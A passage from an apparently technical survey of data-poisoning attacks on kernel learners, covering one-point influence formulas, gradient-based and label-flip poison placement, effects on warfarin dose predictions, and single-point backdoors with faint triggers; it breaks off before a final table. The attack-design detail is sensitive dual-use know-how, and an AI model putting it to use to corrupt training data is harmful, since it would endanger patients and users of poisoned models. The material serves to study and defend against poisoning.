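If q clean points share an input with one poison point, and k(x, x) = 1, the formula gives the poison label a weight of 1/(q + 1 + σ²) in the prediction at that input. When σ² = 0.1, the weight is 0.91 with no clean points, 0.48 with one, 0.09 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred.

Sparse regions are therefore the easiest to attack. Far from all data, a Gaussian process with mean zero predicts roughly zero, and a single poison point can change that prediction to nearly any value the attacker can submit. A warfarin model would be most vulnerable for patients with rare combinations of age, weight and genes. Its average accuracy could stay high despite the damage, since few test patients would resemble these patients. A defender can find these regions by checking where the variance c(x, x) is high, which does not depend on the labels when the model's settings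 are fixed.

A larger ridge term σ² weakens each poison point. Wherever the attacker places a single point, the change at xₐ is at most the model's error bar at xₐ times the size of the surprise, divided by 2σ, because c(xₚ, xₐ)² is at most c(xₚ, xₚ)c(xₐ, xₐ). But a larger ridge term also makes the clean model less accurate. In the worked example, raising σ² from 0.1 to 1 cuts the change at 1.2 from 1.44 to 0.60, but it also shrinks the clean model's prediction at its own training point from −0.91 to −0.50, when the label is −1. An attacker can also recover some of the lost effect by adding copies of the poison point, since ten copies reduce its noise term from 1 to 0.1.

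The length scale controls how the damage spreads to other inputs. The next table repeats the worked example with σ² = 0.1 and three length scales. The weight is the change in the prediction at the poison input, as a fraction of the surprise (the poison label minus the original prediction there).

| Length scale | Weight at the poison input | Change at 1.2 | Change at 2 | Change at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
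| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.57 |

With a short length scale, the clean point doesn't affect the prediction at 1, so the poison label gets the largest weight that σ² allows there, but its effect disappears before the test input at 2. With a long length scale, the weight is smaller but the change extends past 4. Using only one clean point makes long length scales seem more vulnerable than they usually are, because in a larger dataset they also let more clean points influence each prediction. In the extreme case where the kernel treats all inputs as identical, one poison point among n clean ones has a weight of 1/(n + 1 + σ²) everywhere.

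Hayase and Oh used a small artificial example to show how locality limits a backdoor. Two parallel rows of 201 clean points represent two classes, and the trigger shifts an input out of the plane of the rows. With the Laplace kernel, the best single poison point they could find changed the predicted class of only one triggered input, and its influence was negligible more than ten units away along the row. With the neural tangent kernel, a single poison point was enough to flip the predictions for the whole row.

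### One point in a very local classifier

Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, describe an extreme case of locality, a "secure" classifier that nobody can fool by slightly altering a test input. If the input is within a fixed radius ρ of a training point, the classifier assigns it that point's class. Otherwise, it returns no class. They assume that every input within the radius belongs to that class, so an attacker who moves an input within ρ of another class's training point has changed the input's true class.

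A Gaussian process behaves this way if it can abstain and no input is similar to two training points at once. Its kernel matrix is then the identity, and it learns nothing about the space between its training points. Grosse, Smith and Backes remark that this classifier is highly vulnerable to poisoning, because one injected point determines how every input within its radius is classified.

The one-point formula gives the same result. If the poison point is dissimilar to every clean point, its variance is 1 and the clean prediction there is 0. Without noise, the change at xₐ is then k(xₚ, xₐ)yₚ, so the poison label alone determines the prediction nearby. Inputs that the classifier used to reject now receive the attacker's class. The guarantee applies only far from the clean data, because a clean point close to the poison point also affects the prediction. The authors make this remark in passing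 and did not test it. The conference version, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2021), omits it from the formal analysis.

Hayase and Oh seem to say the opposite. As the length scale shrinks, regression with the Laplace kernel approaches a nearest-neighbour rule, which they call naturally robust to backdoors made from a few points. The "secure" classifier is also a nearest-neighbour rule, with a cut-off distance added. The two papers concern different attackers. A backdoor has to work on many different triggered inputs, and a short length scale prevents one point from affecting them all. An attacker who wants to change the prediction for one unusual patient needs the added point to affect only a small region, and a short length scale removes the influence of the clean data that would otherwise counteract it.

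Accuracy on clean data may not be enough to choose a length scale. Grosse, Smith and Backes trained Gaussian process classifiers with a short and a long length scale on several datasets. On a banknote forgery task, length scales of 0.3 and 2 both gave 100% accuracy. On telling handwritten threes from eights, length scales of 1 and 8 gave 93.4% and 97.1%. When the accuracies are this close, a user who cares about poisoning can choose between strong local damage and weaker damage that spreads further.

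## Choosing points to raise test error

An attacker who wants worse predictions in general needs poison points that raise the error on many ordinary inputs. Researchers have used gradients to improve such points in small steps, and have also tried rules that need little computation, such as reversing the most extreme labels. The gradient attacks are older, but the broadest test on kernel methods used the simpler rules.

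### Following the gradient

The gradient method starts with one poison point and calculates how the victim's error would change if the point moved slightly. The attacker then moves the point in the direction that raises the error fastest, and repeats. Moving the point also changes the trained model, so the calculation treats the victim's training as an equation that must still hold as the point moves.

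For kernel ridge regression with fixed settings, the equation is

(K + σ²I)α = y,

where α holds the model's coefficients and K and y include the poison point. A small move of the poison input changes the kernel matrix by dK. The labels stay the same, so the coefficients must change by an amount dα that keeps the two sides equal:

dK α + (K + σ²I) dα = 0, which gives dα = −(K + σ²I)⁻¹ dK α.

The prediction at a validation input v is k(v)ᵀα, so moving the poison point changes it by dk(v)ᵀα + k(v)ᵀdα. The first term is the effect of the poison point's changed similarity to v, and the second is the effect of refitting α. To get the change in total squared error, the attacker multiplies each prediction's change by twice the current error at that input and sums over the validation set. The attacker computes this for every feature of the poison input, moves the input in the direction that raises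 the error, retrains the model, and repeats until the error stops rising.

The kernel affects how well the gradient can guide the placement of a poison point. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity between two inputs changes fastest when they are one length scale apart. At five length scales, it changes about 30,000 times more slowly. If a poison point starts that far from all the data, the gradient gives the attacker almost no indication of where to move it, which is one reason to start from a copy of a real example.

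### From digits to nonlinear regression

Biggio and colleagues used this method against support vector machines in 2012. Their attacker copies a training example, flips its label and then moves the input, keeping the label fixed. Earlier attacks on nonlinear kernel learners produced points only in the kernel's feature space, which an attacker has no practical way to turn into real inputs. The 2012 attack avoids this problem because its calculation depends on the poison input only through kernel values, which the attacker can differentiate directly.

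The training equation is harder to use with support vector machines because their training points fall into three groups. A point well inside its own class's region has a coefficient of zero, and a badly misclassified point has a coefficient at a fixed maximum. Only points on the margin, a strip around the decision boundary, have coefficients that adjust smoothly. The equation is valid only until a point moves from one group to another, so Biggio and colleagues take small steps of constant size and update the trained model after each. If the poison point moves to where its false label looks correct, its coefficient falls to zero and the search stalls. Kernel ridge regression has no such groups, so its gradient is easier to follow.

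The main experiment used pairs of handwritten digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each classifier trained on 100 images, and the attacker measured the poison's effect on 500 others. Adding one poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack visibly altered the images; for instance, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. The false label alone caused part of the damage, but altering the image raised the error well beyond that.

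Those figures come from example runs, and the results varied a lot when Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment on other samples. The digit classifiers also used a linear kernel. The only test with a Gaussian kernel used artificial data with two features and 50 training points, and there the search reached the highest classification error in the area. The paper therefore shows that the method can work with a local kernel, but it doesn't measure how much the attack damages a classifier with such a kernel on real data.

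Jagielski and colleagues extended the method to linear regression. Regression labels are numbers, so the attacker can adjust the false label along with the features, and this often made the attack much stronger. They also showed that, in a simplified case, each gradient step moves the point further from the original regression line and shifts the fitted line further in the direction it has already moved. Nothing in a linear model reverses this movement, so the point tends to end up at the edge of the permitted range.

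In 2021 Weerasinghe and colleagues extended the attack to nonlinear basis functions. The learner transforms each input x into a longer list of features φ(x), such as powers and products of the original ones, and then fits ridge regression to them. Apart from the treatment of the intercept, this is kernel ridge regression with the kernel φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), so the attacked learner is close to the ones considered here. The attack starts from randomly chosen training examples, moves them along the gradient, and pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original. With 10% poison and moves of at most 0.1 per value, it produced the error increases of 7% to 29% described earlier.

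Weerasinghe and colleagues also varied the ridge parameter λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁴ and found that the attack weakened as λ grew. They attribute this to a large λ making the model linear, and infer that nonlinear models are easier to attack. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a large λ shrinks every weight, including those on linear features, and by the one-point formula a larger λ reduces each poison point's effect. A fair comparison would need linear and nonlinear models with similar amounts of smoothing.

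They name support vector regression as a learner their defence could protect, but they report attack results only for ridge regression. The best evidence on poisoned support vector regression comes from the simpler attacks described below.

### Local optima and cost

Gradient ascent stops at the first peak it reaches, and a local kernel can produce many peaks. Suppose there are four clean examples at 0 and one at 6, all with label 0. The kernel is Gaussian with length scale 1, and σ² = 0.1. The attacker adds one poison point with label 1 and measures its effect on two validation inputs, one at 0 and one at 6. Placing the poison point at 0 raises the squared error by only 0.04, because the four clean examples there keep the prediction close to 0. Placing it at 6 raises the squared error by 0.23, almost six times as much, but a search that starts to the left of about 2.8 moves towards 0 and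 misses this better location.

The same example shows that a small group of poison points raises total test error most where there are about as many clean examples as poison points, even when the test data follow the same distribution as the clean data. Predictions are easiest to change in sparse regions, but few test inputs fall there. If m poison points share an input with q clean ones, the prediction there moves by m/(q + m + σ²) times the gap between the labels. With q test inputs at the same place, the total squared error rises by q times the square of that shift. This increase is greatest when q = m + σ².

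Experiments on linear models confirm that the attack's result depends on how the search is set up. Jagielski and colleagues attacked the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, on house prices with 12% poison. When the search moved only the features, the mean squared error was 0.034 if each false label started as one minus the real label, and 0.08 if it started at the end of the range furthest from the real label. With the first choice of starting label, the error reached 0.369 when the search also moved the labels and was scored on separate validation data. In one case on loan data, a crude attack without optimisation did 11% more damage than the best gradient attack. A gradient attack that does little harm is therefore weak evidence of safety, because its result is only a lower bound on the damage that better-placed points could do.

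Categorical features cause a further problem because they can't change gradually. A patient has one gene variant or another, with no value in between. Earlier attacks treated such categories as ordinary numbers and rounded them afterwards. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the choice of category part of the optimisation, requiring each poison record to have exactly one value per categorical feature. This attack raised the error more than the previous benchmark on both of the paper's datasets. The victim model was again linear ridge regression, but a Gaussian kernel applied to category codes would present the same difficulty.

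The calculation is also slow. In tests by Jagielski and colleagues, the best gradient attack on ridge regression took 337 seconds on the house-price data, while their crude attack produced the same number of points in about a tenth of a second. But an attacker who moves one point at a time against kernel ridge regression can reuse the inverse of the clean matrix, so computing time alone does little to protect even a fairly large dataset.

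### Changing only the labels

An attacker who can change labels but not inputs has an easier problem, because kernel ridge predictions are linear in the labels. Let H be the matrix that maps the n training labels to predictions at the test inputs, with one row of weights w(x)ᵀ for each test input x. Changing the labels by δ changes the predictions by exactly Hδ.

Suppose the attacker's budget limits the sum of the squared label changes to d². The most damaging change is then δ = ±d·v₁, where v₁ is the top right singular vector of H, the unit vector that H stretches the most. If H stretches v₁ by a factor of s₁, the squared changes in the predictions add up to s₁²d². Standard software finds v₁ directly, with no risk of stopping at a local optimum.

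The earlier two-point model is an example, with training points at 0 and 1, a Gaussian kernel with length scale 1, and σ² = 0.1. The predictions of interest are at 0 and 1, and the budget is d = 1.

| Change to the two labels | Change in the two predictions | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| +1, 0 | +0.87, +0.07 | 0.76 |
| +0.71, −0.71 | +0.56, −0.56 | 0.64 |
| +0.71, +0.71 | +0.67, +0.67 | 0.89 |

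The worst change raises both labels equally. A smooth model fits two neighbouring labels that move together, but partly averages out changes in opposite directions. The worst change also moves labels together in larger datasets. For predictions at the training inputs, v₁ is the top eigenvector of the kernel matrix K, and its entries all have the same sign because a Gaussian kernel is always positive. The largest entries usually belong to points in dense clusters, so the worst change is a consistent error shared by many similar examples.

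*A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) derives this attack for label propagation, a relative of kernel regression in which only some of the inputs have labels. Label propagation predicts each missing value as an average of all the other values, weighted by Gaussian similarity, and solves for all the predictions at once. The predictions are again a fixed matrix multiplied by the known labels, so the singular vector gives the worst change to those labels.

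On a regression dataset of 8,000 examples, with labels scaled to the range 0 to 1, the attack raised the root mean squared error from 0.2 to 0.3. The label change was about 8% as large as the labels, with both measured by the square root of the sum of squares. Random noise of the same size raised the error much less.

The singular-vector version maximises the change from the clean model's predictions, so the attacker doesn't need the true test labels. An attacker who has them can account for the clean model's existing errors, but this requires a harder optimisation. Liu and colleagues solve that too, and in their tests knowing the labels added very little damage. Hiding the kernel's length scale from the attacker gave little protection. When the attacker assumed a length scale nearly three times too long, the poisoned error was 0.218 instead of 0.223. Assuming one that was too short weakened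 the attack more, because the calculation then treated the examples as isolated from one another.

Under a budget on squared size, altering one label by 1 uses as much of the budget as altering a hundred labels by 0.1. The attack therefore favours small errors spread over many examples, such as readings from a deliberately miscalibrated sensor. A dishonest contributor is more likely to control a few labels completely, and must then choose which ones to change.

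For a classifier, choosing the best set of labels to flip is much harder. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) notes that the problem is NP-hard for support vector machines, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Flips interact, so two wrong labels side by side can shift a decision boundary that neither would move much alone. The paper's most damaging method builds up groups of flips that work well together, but its faster methods did nearly as much damage on some datasets.

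Their results cover Gaussian kernels as well as linear ones. On artificial data with a curved boundary between the classes, flipping 20 of 200 labels raised the Gaussian classifier's error from 2.5% to 21.75%. On five real datasets, with 500 training examples from each and 20% of the labels flipped, their attack brought the error close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The error barely reached 30% when the labels to flip were chosen at random or by simple distance rules. The attacker knew all the training data, so these are worst-case figures.

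One simple rule was to flip the labels of the points furthest from the decision boundary. It worked fairly well against linear classifiers but poorly against those with a Gaussian kernel. A linear boundary is straight across the whole input space, so a distant point can tilt it. A Gaussian classifier can change its predictions near the distant point and leave the boundary elsewhere almost unchanged.

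Xiao and colleagues also point out that bounded kernels, such as the Gaussian, do not protect against label flips. Other researchers had recommended these kernels because they limit how much a training point with extreme features can influence the model, but a label flip doesn't change a point's features, which remain within the range of ordinary data. A nonlinear boundary may even be easier for an attacker to bend.

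Liu and colleagues cut the accuracy of label propagation from 98.46% to 50% by flipping three labels in a task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. In label propagation, a few labels determine thousands of predictions, so this result should not be applied to kernel ridge regression, where every training example has its own label. The label propagation models also became more resistant as the number of labelled examples grew.

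### Corner points and reversed labels

Jagielski and colleagues used their finding about the edge of the permitted range to design a fast attack called StatP. It draws random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, then rounds every feature to the nearest end of its range. For each point, StatP gets the victim model's prediction and assigns the label at the end of the label range farther from that prediction. The attacker needs the data's mean and covariance and access to the model's predictions, but not the training records.

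StatP worked in tests on linear regression, but it had almost no effect when Müller and colleagues tried it on three nonlinear regressors, including kernel ridge regression and support vector regression with Gaussian kernels. With 10% poison, a neural network's error rose from 0.051 to 0.055. Müller and colleagues call these mean squared errors, but most of their clean models have mean squared errors of about 0.003, so only the relative change is informative. They think the attack has little effect because real inputs rarely sit in the corners of the input space, so a nonlinear model can fit the poison there and the clean data elsewhere.

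The Flip attack keeps the features of real records and falsifies only their labels. For each record in the substitute data, it measures how far the label is from the more distant end of the valid range. It then picks the records with the greatest distances and moves their labels to that end. If labels run from 0 to 1, a selected label of 0.05 becomes 1, and one of 0.98 becomes 0. The attack needs no gradients and no access to the victim's model.

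A small calculation shows why the two attacks behave differently. There are eight features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and σ² = 0.1. Ten clean records lie at the centre of the range, all with label 0.05. The attacker adds one point with label 1, either at the corner where every feature equals 1 or at the centre. The table gives the resulting change in the prediction at the centre.

| Kernel | Poison at the corner | Poison among the clean records |
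|---|---|---|
| Linear | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Gaussian, length scale 0.5 | +0.0002 | +0.09 |

Under the linear kernel, the corner is twice as similar to the centre as the centre is to itself, so moving the poison outwards makes it stronger. Under the Gaussian kernel, the corner is 2.8 length scales from the centre, so little similarity remains, and the clean records cancel most of that. A false label placed among the clean records contradicts them directly, and both models predict a value between the false label and the clean ones. The resulting shift of 0.09 adds more than 0.007 to the squared error at that input, over twice the typical clean error of 0.003.

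StatP's failure depends on the length scale and the type of data. Under a Gaussian kernel with a very long length scale, the corner counts as close to the centre. In datasets with many yes-or-no features, most values in real records are already 0 or 1, so rounding may not move a point far from the clean data. StatP barely harms kernel regressors on average across varied datasets, but a particular model could still be vulnerable.

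### Twenty-six datasets and warfarin

The broadest test of error-raising attacks on kernel regression is still the 2020 study by Müller and colleagues. They used 26 datasets with at least 1,000 examples each, and cut the largest to 10,000. They set aside substitute data for the attacker, then split the rest four to one into training data and clean test data. The seven regressors were ridge regression, the lasso, elastic net (a mixture of the two), Huber regression, a neural network, and kernel ridge and support vector regression with Gaussian kernels. For the Flip attack, they added poison equal to 0% to 10% of the training data, in steps of two percentage points.

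They re-chose each regressor's settings for every poisoned training set using cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and checks the error on the rest. This test is more realistic than the formulas with fixed settings because the victim could respond to the poison by smoothing more, although the cross-validation data also contained poison.

The mean squared error of most regressors rose roughly linearly with the amount of poison, doubling at 4%, as mentioned earlier. Kernel ridge regression was about as vulnerable as the linear models. It penalises the square of each error, so a false label's influence on the fit keeps growing as the label moves further from the model's prediction. Huber regression and support vector regression were less vulnerable because they penalise large errors in proportion to their size, so once a false label is far enough from the prediction,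 moving it further does not increase its influence.

The size of the increase suggests that the poison moved some predictions much more than others. If 4% poison moved every prediction by the same amount, the shift could be at most about 0.04 on the zero-to-one label scale, which would add roughly 0.0015 to the mean squared error. The actual increase was about 0.003. The newly chosen settings could also explain the difference if they made the models worse by themselves. If the damage was uneven, the average error understates the risk for the inputs that most resemble the poison.

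In the warfarin test with 2% poison, Müller and colleagues also counted how many patients would receive an acceptable dose, meaning one within 20% of their true dose. The errors below are mean absolute errors, apparently in milligrams a week.

| Regressor | Clean error | Error with 2% poison | Fall in patients with an acceptable dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21.1% |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22.3% |
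| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22.3% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21.3% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11.4% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14.1% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | −1.1% (a slight rise) |

Kernel ridge regression had almost the same errors as ordinary ridge regression, both before and after the attack. On this dataset, the Gaussian kernel's flexibility added very little accuracy and no protection against Flip.

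Support vector regression's error rose by 15%, against 31% for kernel ridge, but even without poison it was barely more accurate than the poisoned kernel ridge model, so the smaller increase is a poor reason to prefer it here. Huber regression was accurate and almost unaffected, but its loss function handles outliers like Flip's reversed labels well. Against the gradient attack of Jagielski and colleagues, it sometimes did worse than ordinary ridge regression with no defence.

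These scores don't show whether the predicted doses are too high or too low, which matters to patients. In the version of the data that Jagielski and colleagues used, the median dose was 30 mg a week and nine in ten patients received 52.5 mg or less. If the valid range extends to the few very high doses, Flip would mostly copy patients on low doses, whose labels are furthest from an end of the range, and label the copies with the maximum dose. This would push predictions upwards for the people who need the least warfarin. The harm would also depend heavily on that maximum, since a false label's effect grows with its distance from the model's prediction.

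Jagielski and colleagues measured larger changes on warfarin with more poison and a stronger attack. Their gradient attack changed the lasso's predicted doses by at least 139% for half of the patients at a 20% poisoning rate, and by at least 75% at an 8% rate. Both results are for linear models, and the attacker could choose the features of the false records as well as the labels. The results show how much more damage an attack can do than Flip, but not how one would affect a model with a Gaussian kernel.

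Few newer studies fill that gap. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested linear regression and neural networks in 2026, and Guedes-Ayala and colleagues attacked linear ridge regression in 2025. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) included a linear support vector machine in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. Randomly changing 20% of its training labels cut its accuracy on handwritten digits from 84.0% to 79.1%. Granziol analyses nonlinear kernels, but his theory concerns backdoors. Newer measurements do not appear to have superseded the 2020 and 2021 figures for kernel regressors. Those figures cover Gaussian kernels and basis functions, so the Laplace kernel and neural tangent kernels remain largely untested against Flip.

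## Choosing points to plant a backdoor

A backdoor is harder to build than a local error because the attacker's points must change the prediction for every input that carries the trigger, including inputs the attacker has never seen. They must also barely change predictions for clean inputs, so that nobody notices. In the one-point formula, the reach c(xₚ, x) must therefore be large at every triggered input and close to zero at every clean one.

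Keeping clean predictions unchanged is often easy. Without a ridge term, the reach is zero at every clean training input, wherever the attacker puts the poison. Reaching all the triggered inputs at once is harder, and the difficulty depends mainly on the kernel.

### One point in a linear model

Choosing points to plant a backdoor is easy with a linear kernel, as an artificial dataset from Hayase and Oh shows. The dataset has two rows of points. One row contains the points (a, 1, 0), labeled +1, and the other contains the points (a, −1, 0), labeled −1, for each integer a from −100 to 100. The trigger adds 1 to the third coordinate, z, which is 0 throughout the clean data.

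A linear model without a ridge term learns f = b from these rows, where b is the second coordinate. If the attacker adds one point at (0, −1, s) with label +1, the model becomes f = b + (2/s)z. Clean predictions don't change, because z = 0 there. A triggered input from the negative row gets −1 + 2/s, which is +1 when s = 1. All 201 of these inputs flip, because the model has a single weight for z and the clean data don't constrain it.

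Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, prove a general version for linear regression with a ridge penalty. Their attacker adds one record of length η in a chosen direction, with label 1, and wants the trained model to predict at least 1 − φ for it, where φ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. If the clean records have no extent in that direction, the attack always succeeds once

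η > σ√((1 − φ)/φ).

The one-point formula gives the same threshold, because the prediction at the poison record is η²/(η² + σ²). With σ² = 1 and φ = 0.1, a length of η = 3 is enough.

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the poison record to an input. In the proof, the attacker picks the multiple separately for each input so that the model predicts exactly 1. If the model predicts −1 for the input and 0.9 for the poison record, the multiple is 2/0.9, or about 2.2. The attacker must therefore be able to query the trained model and make the multiple as large as necessary.

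Clean records that do extend in the chosen direction pull the weight back. Suppose labels and predictions stay between −K and K, and let S be an upper limit on the summed lengths of the clean records along the direction, one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The attack then succeeds with at least that probability if

η > (KS + √(K²S² + φ(1 − φ)σ²))/φ.

The attacker needs the number of training records, the strength of the penalty, the range of the outputs, and the mean and variance of the summed lengths, which give S. They don't need the individual records.

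The length required by the guarantee can be impractical. A thousand records that average 0.1 along the direction give an S of about 100. With K = 1 and φ = 0.1, the guarantee requires a poison record about 2,000 long, which any check on the range of values would reject. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and much shorter records worked in the experiments.

The same work also appears as *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, where the attacker can choose the direction at random. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every record in a fixed set, provided the set isn't too large. For 8,000 images with 3,072 values each, a bound in the paper gives a chance above 99.9% that no image has a cosine larger than 0.1 with the direction. The attacker has no such guarantee for a table with ten features and thousands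 of rows.

Peinemann and colleagues prove that if the poison direction is completely unused, the poisoned and clean models agree on every clean input, because the training loss splits into two separate problems, one for the weight along that direction and one for everything else. They checked this by adding a column of zeros to each dataset and putting the poison there. The two models' predictions on 100 test records, rounded to two decimals, were identical.

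The result for directions that the clean data do use is weaker. It bounds the error on clean inputs by roughly the model's expected error on the poisoned distribution, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. If one extreme record has distorted the whole fit, that expected error is large and the bound guarantees little.

In the experiments, the researchers placed the poison in the direction where each dataset varies least. On a dataset that predicts the motor impairment of Parkinson's patients from voice measurements, one poison record of length 1 raised the clean mean squared error from 0.165 to 0.166, and every triggered test record received the attacker's label. Linear classifiers for spam and phishing websites also gave the attacker's label to every triggered input, while clean accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.8% for spam and from 92.5% to 92.4% for phishing. The researchers found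 these directions by analysing the datasets, so the attacker in the experiments had better information than the theorem requires.

In the Parkinson's data, the variance along the chosen direction was 6.5 × 10⁻¹², which suggests that some columns almost duplicate others. Redundant columns are common in real tables. If a table lists weight in both kilograms and pounds, a record in which the two disagree lies in a direction along which clean records don't vary. Removing constant and duplicate columns before training would eliminate the directions that are easiest for an attacker to exploit.

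### The neural tangent backdoor attack

With nonlinear kernels, the attacker has to search for good points. Hayase and Oh designed their search to work with the neural tangent kernel. The victim model separates trucks from deer in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and the trigger is the pattern of faint vertical stripes described earlier. The attacker trains a network on the clean photographs and computes the kernel from its gradients at the final weights.

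All poison images carry the label "deer", so the attacker chooses only the pixels. The objective is to minimise

½ Σ (k̃(v)ᵀK̃⁻¹ỹ − u)²

over the poison images. This is the closed-form expression from earlier without the ridge term, summed over plain photographs with their true labels and striped ones with the label "deer".

The attacker adds the stripes to every training photograph, which gives thousands of candidates, and uses the one-point formula to calculate how each would change all the predictions in the objective. The attacker then adds the best candidate to the poison set and repeats the comparison with that image included, until the set is full.

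Gradient steps then adjust the pixels. Hayase and Oh used a method that estimates the curvature of the objective as it runs, because plain gradient descent was either very slow or ended at poor solutions. The optimisation took 5 to 12 hours on four data-centre GPUs, depending on the number of poison images.

They repeated the attack with a different trigger, a chequered 3 × 3 pixel patch at a random position. The table gives attack success rates for regression with the kernel itself.

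| Poison images | Stripes, images seen in training | Stripes, test images | Patch, images seen in training | Patch, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85.2% | – | – |
| 3 | 100% | 92.8% | 99.9% | 74.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 95.2% | 99.0% | 79.8% |
| 30 | 100% | 96.4% | 93.8% | 82.3% |

One poison image among about 8,000 controlled the prediction for 85.2% of striped test photographs. Most of the failures were in generalising, since the same image worked on every photograph seen in training. Adding more poison images narrowed this gap between training and test photographs.

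It is less clear how much the careful design contributed. Hayase and Oh compared their images with ordinary striped ones only on trained networks, where small attacks did much less damage. An ordinary striped truck might also do well against the kernel, in which case the 85.2% would be due more to the kernel's vulnerability than to the search.

### Why the optimiser weakens the trigger

The finished poison images have fainter stripes than the test images, and the stripes became fainter still when Hayase and Oh allowed fewer poison images. This is counterintuitive, because faint stripes seem like a poor way to teach a model about strong ones.

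Their explanation is the effect already seen in the noise-free formula, where a poison point close to a clean one has a larger influence. Let p be the part of the poison image's feature vector that the clean data can't reproduce, and t the same part for a test photograph with the full trigger. In a first-order approximation, p is proportional to the perturbation that the attacker adds to the training photograph. The label is +1 and the clean prediction is about −1, so the surprise is about 2 and the change in the test prediction is

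Δf ≈ 2 (p·t)/(p·p).

Halving the perturbation doubles the response to the full trigger. The model has to fit a big change in label over a small change in the image, and it extrapolates that steep slope to the full stripes.

The attacker needs this steepness because the same stripes affect each photograph differently. Suppose the full trigger leaves a remainder of the same length on every photograph, and the poison image carries the stripes at a fraction s of full strength. The trigger then changes a prediction by 2c/s, where c is the cosine between p and t, so it flips a prediction of −1 to a positive number when c > s/2. If the poison image carries the stripes at full strength, the backdoor works only on photographs with a cosine above 0.5, but at a quarter of full strength the cosine only has to exceed 0.125.

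With more poison images, each can cover the photographs it aligns with best, so the attacker needs less steepness. This is consistent with the stronger stripes in the larger poison sets. Stripes that are too faint can also make predictions overshoot the target. If s = 0.3, a photograph with a cosine of 0.9 gets a prediction of 5, which the squared objective penalizes as much as a prediction of −3.

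The pattern was less regular for the patch trigger. The optimiser faded the patch on some images and left it untouched on others. Hayase and Oh suspect that the search got stuck, which may partly explain why the patch attack was weaker.

The first-order argument also assumes that there is no ridge term and that the clean data leave the trigger's direction free. A linear model shows what happens when neither is true. Let the trigger change one feature that has mean zero and variance v in n clean records and is uncorrelated with the other features. The attacker adds m poison points with the trigger at strength s. With plenty of clean records, the change at a test input with the trigger at strength 1 is approximately

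Δf ≈ ms/(ms² + σ² + nv) × surprise.

When σ² and v are both zero, this reduces to the 1/s rule. Otherwise, the effect peaks at s = √((σ² + nv)/m). With one poison point and σ² + nv = 0.01, the factor multiplying the surprise is 0.99 at full strength, 5 at a tenth of full strength, and 2.75 at 3% of full strength. Below the peak, the poison point is so similar to its clean neighbours that the model treats its label as noise.

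*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* proves that there is a peak with the same shape. For squared loss and two normally distributed classes with different means, the model's alignment with the trigger has the form Aα/(B + Cα²), where α is the trigger's strength in training. The paper also proves that the most damaging trigger lies in the direction where the clean data vary least. The approximate formula gives the same answer, because the clean variance v appears in the denominator alongside the ridge term.

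In the linear theory, the best training strength falls as the number of poison points grows, but in the neural tangent experiments, Hayase and Oh's optimiser raised it. The likely reason is that a trigger changes every input's features in the same way in a linear model, so additional points can only reinforce one another, whereas under the neural tangent kernel different points can affect different photographs.

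An attacker who cares about concealment may still prefer a stronger training trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* proves for squared loss that the model's alignment with the true difference between the classes increases with trigger strength α. Clean accuracy also rose with α in the paper's experiment with logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes and 5% poison. The model can easily fit strongly marked poison through the trigger alone, so the poison interferes less with the rest of the model.

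### Neural tangent and Laplace kernels

To test whether any kernel would be this easy to backdoor, Hayase and Oh ran their gradient search against the neural tangent kernel and the Laplace kernel on the truck and deer photographs, starting from random images. One poison image gave 100% success on training images under the neural tangent kernel, while ten gave 11% under the Laplace kernel. Clean accuracy was 93% for both. They conclude that the Laplace kernel apparently can't learn the backdoor without losing accuracy on clean images.

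The gap is very large, but the experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion. The 11% comes from one search that started from random images, which are far from the data, and gradient searches do badly against local kernels from such starting points. Starting from real striped photographs might have worked better. The kernels also differ in more than their shape. The neural tangent kernel in the main attack comes from a network that has already learned to tell trucks from deer, while the Laplace kernel compares raw inputs by distance.

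The two-row dataset removes these complications. In that dataset, one poison point flipped the whole row under the neural tangent kernel but only a single input under the Laplace kernel. The data has three coordinates, so Hayase and Oh could search directly for the best strength s of the poison point. For the neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network, the backdoor kept getting stronger as s approached zero, and they set s to one millionth. For the Laplace kernel, the best choice was s = 1.

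A faint trigger gains an attacker little against the Laplace kernel, because the kernel has a sharp peak at zero distance. As the poison point approaches a clean point, the resistance and the reach both fall only in proportion to the distance between them, so their ratio doesn't keep growing. The first-order argument needs a kernel that is smooth at zero distance.

The Gaussian kernel is smooth there, and it is much more common in practice than either of the two in the experiment. It is also a product of one factor per coordinate, which gives the two-row example an exact solution. Without a ridge term, the triggered input at position a flips when

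exp(−a²/2ℓ²) × (exp(s/ℓ²) − 1)/(exp(s²/2ℓ²) − 1) > 1.

For small s, the fraction is close to 2/s, so the faint-trigger effect is present. The table counts how many of the 201 triggered inputs flip after the attacker adds one point.

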